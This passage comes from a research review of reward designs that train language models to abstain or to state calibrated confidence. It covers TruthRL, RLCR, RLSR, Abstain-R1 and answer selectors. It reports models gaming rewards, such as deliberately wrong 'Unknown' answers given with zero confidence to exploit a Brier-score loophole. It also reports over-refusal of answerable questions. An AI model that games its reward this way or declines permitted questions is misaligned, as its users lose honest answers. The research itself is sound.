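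They measured D for TruthRL and for three confidence scores computed on the starting model. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and dataset, the results were:

| Method | Declined questions that were originally wrong |
|---|---|
| Average log-probability of the answer's tokens | 59.5% |
| Model's probability that its own answer is true | 74.8% |
| Semantic entropy | 84.6% |
| TruthRL | 84.3% |

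Semantic entropy samples ten more answers to each question, groups those with the same meaning and measures how widely they are spread. It chose what to decline as well as TruthRL did, but it needs the extra answers for every question. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers, which lowered its risk in all nine cases, by an average of 5.1 points. For Qwen2.5 on TriviaQA, the risk was 16.2% with TruthRL and 22.1% with semantic entropy. TruthRL's better answers lowered its risk by 6.1 points, and its slightly worse refusals raised it by 0.2. Feng and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about image classifiers with a reject output.

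This suggests training the model only to answer correctly, with a reward of +1 or −1, and selecting answers afterwards. Zhang and colleagues call this TAPS (train for accuracy, then post-hoc select). They selected answers with either semantic entropy or a probe, a small logistic regression that predicts correctness from the model's internal state at the end of its answer. The table gives the average selective risk at the coverage of each abstention-trained model.

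| Coverage taken from | That method | Starting model, semantic entropy | Starting model, probe | Accuracy-trained model, semantic entropy | Accuracy-trained model, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 28.98% | 23.61% | 24.77% | 22.83% | 20.86% |
| TruthRL, reward −.5 | 27.33% | 30.97% | 31.18% | 26.97% | 25.88% |
| TruthRL, reward 0 | 26.93% | 31.29% | 31.46% | 27.39% | 26.04% |
| TruthRL, reward .5 | 28.08% | 31.40% | 31.46% | 27.46% | 25.95% |
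| UCPO | 31.96% | 24.63% | 26.14% | 25.53% | 22.55% |

On average, the accuracy-trained model with the probe had a risk 8.1 points lower than R-Tuning, 9.4 points lower than UCPO and 1.5 points lower than TruthRL. The evidence against R-Tuning and UCPO is strong, since both did worse than even the starting model with semantic entropy. The lead over TruthRL is less certain because it comes entirely from Qwen3-8B, where it was 5.1 points. TruthRL was ahead by 0.3 points on the other two models, and the paper doesn't report how much results vary between training runs.

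Accuracy training can also damage the confidence scores. It raised accuracy by 2.4 to 5.9 points in every case, but on Llama the three scores that need no labels often ranked answers much worse afterwards. The probe still worked well because the researchers refitted it to the trained model, which a user should do too.

A probe can also rank the answers that a TruthRL model gives. On Qwen3-8B, this combination sometimes beat the accuracy-trained model at low coverage. The probe can lower coverage but not raise it, because the model wrote no answers to the questions it declined.

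### A trained policy against an answer selector

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, made a similar comparison with Qwen3-14B. Each prompt stated a threshold τ. The reward was 1 − τ for a correct answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for a refusal, so answering has a higher expected reward than refusing exactly when p, the probability that the answer is correct, exceeds τ. They trained four variants of the answering model with this reward, three times each. For comparison, they kept the original model's answers and trained a separate selector to judge whether each one was correct. They calibrated the selector on 500 further TriviaQA questions and gave an answer only if the selector's estimated probability that it was correct exceeded τ.

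The table shows results on 2,000 TriviaQA questions, averaged over thresholds of .65 and .85. The answering models were not trained at either threshold. The score is the average reward.

| Method | Coverage | Selective risk | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, calibrated estimate of its own correctness | 20.2% | 23.0% | .024 |
| Best of the four trained answering models | 27.6% | 22.1% | .009 |
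| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | .042 |

The selector answered more questions than either alternative and made fewer errors, so its advantage does not depend on comparing them at equal coverage. However, the answering models were trained on 504 questions and the selector on 2,000, so a longer reinforcement learning run might do better. Exact matching against reference answers also marked some valid answers as wrong, but correcting the labels in a sample of 150 responses barely changed the selector's lead over the original model.

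Raising τ from .65 to .85 halved the selector's coverage, from about 41% to 21%, but reduced the trained answering model's coverage by only two points. One reason, according to Terven and colleagues, is that when all eight sampled responses are answers, τ lowers every reward by the same amount, and subtracting the group average cancels it. With two correct answers among the eight, a correct one scores 6/7 above the average of the others at every τ. The model therefore learns about the threshold only from groups in which it sometimes declines.

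The selector was calibrated on TriviaQA, and that calibration did not transfer to Natural Questions. On 500 questions from Natural Questions, 43% of the selector's answers were wrong and it scored −.012, worse than if it had declined every question.

A selector can stop the model before it completes an answer. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) trains a probe to predict, while the model is writing, whether the final answer will be correct, and stops the model when the estimate falls below the abstention reward. On hard mathematics problems, a small model with 16% accuracy reached 64% on the tenth of problems it completed, compared with 34% for the baselines. Here the user can change the abstention reward without retraining the model.

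### When selecting afterwards is not enough

Selection works when the system can withhold a finished answer without harm, but an agent that acts in several steps may have made an irreversible mistake before it declines. Arora and colleagues trained a model to play Minesweeper, where revealing a mine ends the game. With no reward for stopping safely, the model won 67.4% of games and hit a mine in 17.0%. With a reward of 0.5 for avoiding mines without finishing, it won 77.4% and hit a mine in 6.0%. When trained on the usual expected reward instead, with the same 0.5, the model never won and never hit a mine.

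Some questions have no correct answer, such as a mathematics problem that leaves out a necessary quantity. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. On unanswerable questions, declining earns 0.3, correctly explaining what is missing adds 0.7, and any other response earns 0. On answerable questions, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and declining earns −1.

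Unlike TruthRL's reward, these rewards set the threshold for declining on u, the probability that a question is unanswerable. Suppose the model would answer 60% of answerable questions correctly and explain what is missing in 80% of unanswerable ones. Declining then earns .86u − (1 − u) on average and answering earns .6(1 − u), so declining earns more when u exceeds .65. If the question clearly has an answer, declining never earns more, however unlikely the model is to find the answer. These rewards therefore teach a model to recognize questions that nobody could answer from the information given, rather than to decline what it doesn't know, as TruthRL's does.

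The table shows the effect of the penalty for declining answerable questions.

| Model | Correct on answerable questions | Declined answerable questions | Declined unanswerable questions | Declined and correctly explained what was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| No penalty | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| Penalty of .5 | 57.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% | 50.4% |
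| Penalty of 1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |

Without the penalty, the model declined more than a third of the answerable questions. Raising the penalty from 0.5 to 1 made it decline fewer answerable questions and more unanswerable ones, so here the model got better at telling the two apart. It still declined a fifth of the answerable questions. The training data mattered more than the size of the penalty. When Liang and colleagues left unanswerable questions out of training, the model declined only 4.4% of them in the test.

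## Rewards that teach a language model to state its confidence

Changing the reward for declining hardly changed how often TruthRL's models answered. Alternatively, the model can answer every question and state the probability that its answer is correct, and the user can set the threshold for accepting an answer. The user can apply Chow's rule directly to these probabilities only if they are accurate, not just correctly ranked.

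### A reward for accurate probabilities

The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model states, so it gives no incentive to state an accurate probability. A proper scoring rule gives that incentive through a penalty that depends on the stated probability q and the outcome a (1 for correct, 0 for wrong). The expected penalty is lowest when q equals the true probability that the answer is correct. The best-known example is the Brier score, (q − a)², which is also the squared form of the correctness-aware loss for classifiers.

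Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the Brier score from the usual reward and call the method RLCR, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards:

reward = a − (q − a)²

If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the average reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero only when q = p. For an answer with p = .7, the rewards are:

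| Stated confidence | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| .50 | .75 | −.25 | .45 |
| .70 | .91 | −.49 | .49 |
| .90 | .99 | −.81 | .45 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | .40 |

The best average reward is p², where p is the chance that the answer is correct, so the model still does better by choosing the answer more likely to be correct. The highest average reward is .49 for an answer with a 70% chance of being correct and .16 for one with a 40% chance.

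The Brier score alone would not have this property. With p = .7, its average penalty is at least .21, whereas a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 has no penalty. The correctness term prevents this only if its weight is large enough. If the Brier score counts double, the best average reward for an honest attempt is p − 2p(1 − p), which is negative for any p between 0 and one half, so a deliberately wrong answer to a hard question earns more, with a reward of 0. The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, has the same problem at equal weight when p is below about .65.

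### An average over all thresholds

Behaviourally calibrated reinforcement learning derives similar rewards from the decision to answer or abstain. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* how Wu and colleagues developed it from a scoring scheme by Kalai and colleagues. For a threshold t, a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), so answering has a positive expected reward only when the probability p of being correct is above t.

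Stating a confidence of q amounts to answering at every threshold below q and abstaining at every threshold above it. Adding up the rewards over all thresholds, with a weight w(t) for each, gives

reward if correct: ∫ w(t) dt, from 0 to q

reward if wrong: −∫ w(t) · t/(1 − t) dt, from 0 to q

With w(t) = 2(1 − t), the rewards for right and wrong answers are 2q − q² and −q², which is the RLCR reward. With equal weights, w(t) = 1, they are q and q + ln(1 − q), which penalizes confident wrong answers more. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.9 then gets a reward of −1.40 instead of −0.81.

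Tan and colleagues proved that if every threshold has a positive weight, the best policy is to give the answer most likely to be correct and state the true probability that it is correct. Such a reward therefore determines both the ranking of answers by confidence and the confidence values themselves. If all the weight is on one threshold, as in TruthRL, the stated confidence affects the reward only by being above or below that threshold.

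### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two passages. They removed one or both passages from two thirds of the questions. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence score.

For comparison, they trained the same model with the correctness reward alone, then fitted two confidence estimators to its answers: a linear probe on its final layer and a separate classifier as large as the model. The six new datasets in the table cover general knowledge, science and mathematics.

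| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA AUROC | HotpotQA ECE | New datasets, accuracy | New datasets, AUROC | New datasets, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | .54 | 53% | 53.3% | .54 | 40% |
| Correctness reward, stated confidence | 63.0% | .50 | 37% | 53.9% | .50 | 46% |
| Correctness reward, probe | 63.0% | .55 | 10% | 53.9% | .53 | 38% |
| Correctness reward, separate classifier | 63.0% | .66 | 7% | 53.9% | .58 | 24% |
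| RLCR, stated confidence | 62.1% | .69 | 3% | 56.2% | .68 | 21% |

With the correctness reward, the calibration error on HotpotQA was 37%, equal to the error rate, as it would be if the model claimed to be certain of every answer. RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error but lowered accuracy by about one point.

The written analysis accounts for only part of the improvement in calibration. When the RLCR model skipped the analysis, its calibration error rose to 9%, but its responses were less than half as long. When the model trained for correctness wrote the same kind of analysis, its calibration error fell only from 37% to 34%.

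On mathematics, RLCR lowered the calibration error from 26% to 10%, again with almost no loss of accuracy. The separate classifier matched this error and ranked answers better, with an AUROC of .78 compared with .67 for RLCR. RLCR also reached .78 when Damani and colleagues fine-tuned the model beforehand on 500 examples with uncertainty analyses written by a stronger model, but accuracy on other subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

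### Comparing the rewards

Tan and colleagues compared 13 rewards on three small models: Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters, Qwen 3 with 4 billion and Gemma 4 E2B. They used HotpotQA, a version of it with missing passages, and two collections of mathematics problems, BigMath and DeepMath. They trained only Qwen 2.5 on all four datasets. One family of rewards puts more weight on low thresholds than RLCR does, so it penalizes overstating confidence less than understating it by the same amount. The table shows Qwen 2.5's results with one reward from this family, "lenient on overconfidence", and with five other rewards.

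| Reward | HotpotQA with missing passages, accuracy | AUROC | ECE | DeepMath, accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 42.0% | .53 | 55.1% | 42.4% | .50 | 56.9% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | – | 0.5% | 0.0% | – | 0.5% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 28.6% | .89 | 4.1% | 0.0% | – | 0.5% |
| Lenient on overconfidence | 41.7% | .74 | 2.2% | 42.9% | .66 | 1.6% |
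| RLCR | 41.7% | .75 | 6.4% | 40.6% | .66 | 4.7% |
| Equal weights | 40.1% | .74 | 5.0% | 26.4% | .63 | 2.7% |

The second row has nearly perfect calibration and no correct answers, because the model learned to answer wrongly with a confidence near 0. With the doubled Brier score, the model used this loophole only on some questions. On HotpotQA with missing passages, accuracy fell from 62.7% to 53.0% on easy questions and from 21.0% to 9.6% on hard ones. The model often wrote "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, and because these errors are easy to detect, the AUROC was high. The same reward did almost no harm on BigMath, so models do not always learn to exploit a loophole in the reward.

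Among the rewards without a loophole, none had the lowest calibration error on every dataset. The lenient reward had the lowest error on the two datasets in the table, RLCR had the lowest on BigMath, and the equal-weights reward had the lowest on the original HotpotQA. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little, but the drop in accuracy to 26.4% on DeepMath is large enough to matter. Tan and colleagues suggest that a strong penalty for overconfidence favours low-confidence responses early in training, and that because these are less often correct, the model has fewer correct answers to learn from.

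Tan and colleagues used another language model to judge how often Qwen 3 and Gemma 4 declined to answer HotpotQA questions with missing passages. Qwen 3 declined 13.3% of questions before training, 2.8% after training for correctness, 12.5% after RLCR and 13.1% with equal weights. The confidence rewards therefore preserved most of Qwen 3's existing tendency to decline, but did not increase it.

The reward formulas may explain this. A guess with a 10% chance of being correct earns .10 on average under the correctness reward, but .01 under RLCR and .005 with equal weights. Writing "Unknown" with a confidence of 0 earns 0, so RLCR barely discourages it. Gemma 4 followed this pattern less closely, declining 22.2% of questions before training, 1.6% after RLCR and 14.0% with equal weights.

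### Rewarding the order

Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, reward the order of the answers instead of their stated probabilities. Their method, RLSR (reinforcement learning for selection reward), pools N = 1,536 responses, 32 to each of 48 questions. It ranks them by stated confidence, from r = 1 for the least confident to r = N for the most confident. Each response gets the weight

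α = 1/N + 1/(N − 1) + … + 1/(N − r + 1)

The reward is +α for a correct answer and −α for a wrong one. In the ten-answer example, the most confident answer earns 2.93, while the mistakes in fifth and last place lose 0.85 and 0.10. Each mistake adds a tenth of its loss to AURC. A correct answer's confidence affects AURC only by changing the ranks of mistakes, so Luo and colleagues added the positive reward. Unlike Moon and colleagues' ranking loss for classifiers, RLSR compares all the responses in the pool and requires no particular gap between their confidences.

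The total reward is highest when the responses are ranked by their probability p of being correct, and it stays the same if the confidences change but keep their order. RLSR therefore determines the order of the confidences but not their values. Even the order is less certain, because training credits each response only with its own reward, which averages (2p − 1)α. Responses with p = .6 and p = .95 both earn the most, on average, at the top of the ranking. The incentive is stronger for the second (.9α compared with .2α), which may help to separate them in practice.

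The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B trained on HotpotQA. The new datasets are the same six that Damani and colleagues used.

| Reward | HotpotQA AURC | HotpotQA accuracy at 10% coverage | HotpotQA ECE | New datasets, AURC | New datasets, accuracy at 10% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | .60 | 46.0% | 57% | .44 | 59.1% |
| Correctness only | .56 | 45.5% | 56% | .47 | 52.6% |
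| RLCR | .51 | 53.5% | 5% | .46 | 53.5% |
| RLSR | .44 | 66.0% | 24% | .41 | 62.0% |

RLSR ranked the answers best, while RLCR had by far the lowest calibration error. Accuracy at full coverage was similar for the three trained models, so RLSR's advantage comes mainly from how it ranked the answers. After training on mathematics, RLSR and RLCR had similar AURCs on mathematics problems (.24 and .26).

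The gain on new datasets also depends on a large pool of responses. With 512 responses instead of 1,536, RLSR's AURC on those datasets rose to .48, worse than before training.

Luo and colleagues also tested the models on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, with a target accuracy of 75%. They chose each threshold on 1,272 questions and applied it to 1,273 others. RLSR answered only 38 of these (3.0% coverage) and got 30 right (78.9%), while RLCR answered only 18 (1.4%) and got 13 right (72.2%). These are too few answers to show that one method is better. The model trained only for correctness could not reach the target at any threshold.

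### Can one average figure earn the reward?

A model can earn most of the RLCR reward by giving every answer the same confidence. Suppose that half of its answers have a 90% chance of being correct and half have a 50% chance. Stating these probabilities earns (.81 + .25)/2 = .53 on average, and stating their mean, 70%, every time earns .49. In general, always stating the mean reduces the average reward only by the variance of the true probabilities, which is .04 here.

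RLSR gives a much stronger incentive to distinguish between answers. If the confidences are all equal, every response has the average weight of 1, and the model in this example gets a reward of .40. Ranking the more reliable half of the responses first raises the reward to about .68 in a large pool.

On HotpotQA, the confidence stated by Damani and colleagues' RLCR model scored only slightly better than a constant would have. The model's accuracy was 62.1%, so always stating .621 would give a Brier score of .235, compared with .21 for RLCR. The constant would earn about 94% of the model's reward. The probe's Brier score of .24 was no better than the constant's.

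In Tan and colleagues' comparison, the reward most lenient on overconfidence came close to training the model to state its average accuracy for every question. On DeepMath, the model's calibration error was 8%, but its AUROC was only .54. Its Brier score was .247, slightly worse than the .244 it would have scored by always stating a confidence equal to its accuracy.

Calibration can also be good on average but poor on particular kinds of question. On BigMath, the RLCR model had an overall calibration error of 2.4%. However, its mean confidence was 86% on easy problems, where its accuracy was 95%, and 50% on hard problems, where its accuracy was 31%. Some of this mismatch is unavoidable, because the model cannot always distinguish hard problems from easy ones. Still, someone who uses it mainly for hard problems would get more errors than its stated confidence suggests.

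In three training runs, one of them with the RLCR reward, the average confidence settled at about 10 on a scale from 0 to 100 and stayed there for hundreds of steps. In one response, the model wrote that a passage directly supported its answer, then gave a confidence of 10. Tan and colleagues think it was using a scale from 0 to 10. They repeated these runs and left the originals out of their main results.

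### New questions, probes and repeated samples

RLCR's confidence ranked answers about as well on the new datasets as on HotpotQA (AUROC .68 versus .69), but its calibration error rose from 3% to 21%. Damani and colleagues found another sign of overconfidence when they sampled several answers to the same question. Since only one answer can be correct, the confidences in the different answers should sum to at most 1. The sums were close to 1 on HotpotQA but often higher on other datasets.

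In Luo and colleagues' experiment, the model's AURC on the new datasets was slightly worse after RLCR training than before, which casts doubt even on the ranking of answers by confidence. Anyone using such a model on a new kind of question should therefore use labelled examples to check the ranking and recalibrate the confidences.

In Damani and colleagues' experiment, the model's stated confidence ranked answers better than the linear probe did, clearly on HotpotQA but only slightly on mathematics (.67 compared with .65). But Zhang and colleagues got their best results with a probe. A probe's quality evidently depends on the model, the data and which internal state it reads. Damani and colleagues compared the two scores as alternatives, so their experiment does not show whether stated confidence adds anything to a probe. One could test this by predicting correctness on held-out questions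 from the probe alone and then from both scores.

A model's stated confidence adds information beyond the agreement among its sampled answers. Damani and colleagues generated several answers to each question and found that weighting each answer's vote by its stated confidence gave higher accuracy than a simple majority vote, averaged over seven datasets. Weighted voting also did better than picking the single most confident answer. Repeating only the uncertainty analysis and averaging the resulting confidences helped less, because the model usually stated about the same confidence each time.

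Training a model to decline can still work better than applying a threshold to its stated confidence. Arora and colleagues compared their own method for training a model to decline with RLCR plus a confidence threshold. On mathematics problems, with models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, their method solved more problems and gave fewer wrong answers. The comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from better answers and how much from better decisions about when to decline.
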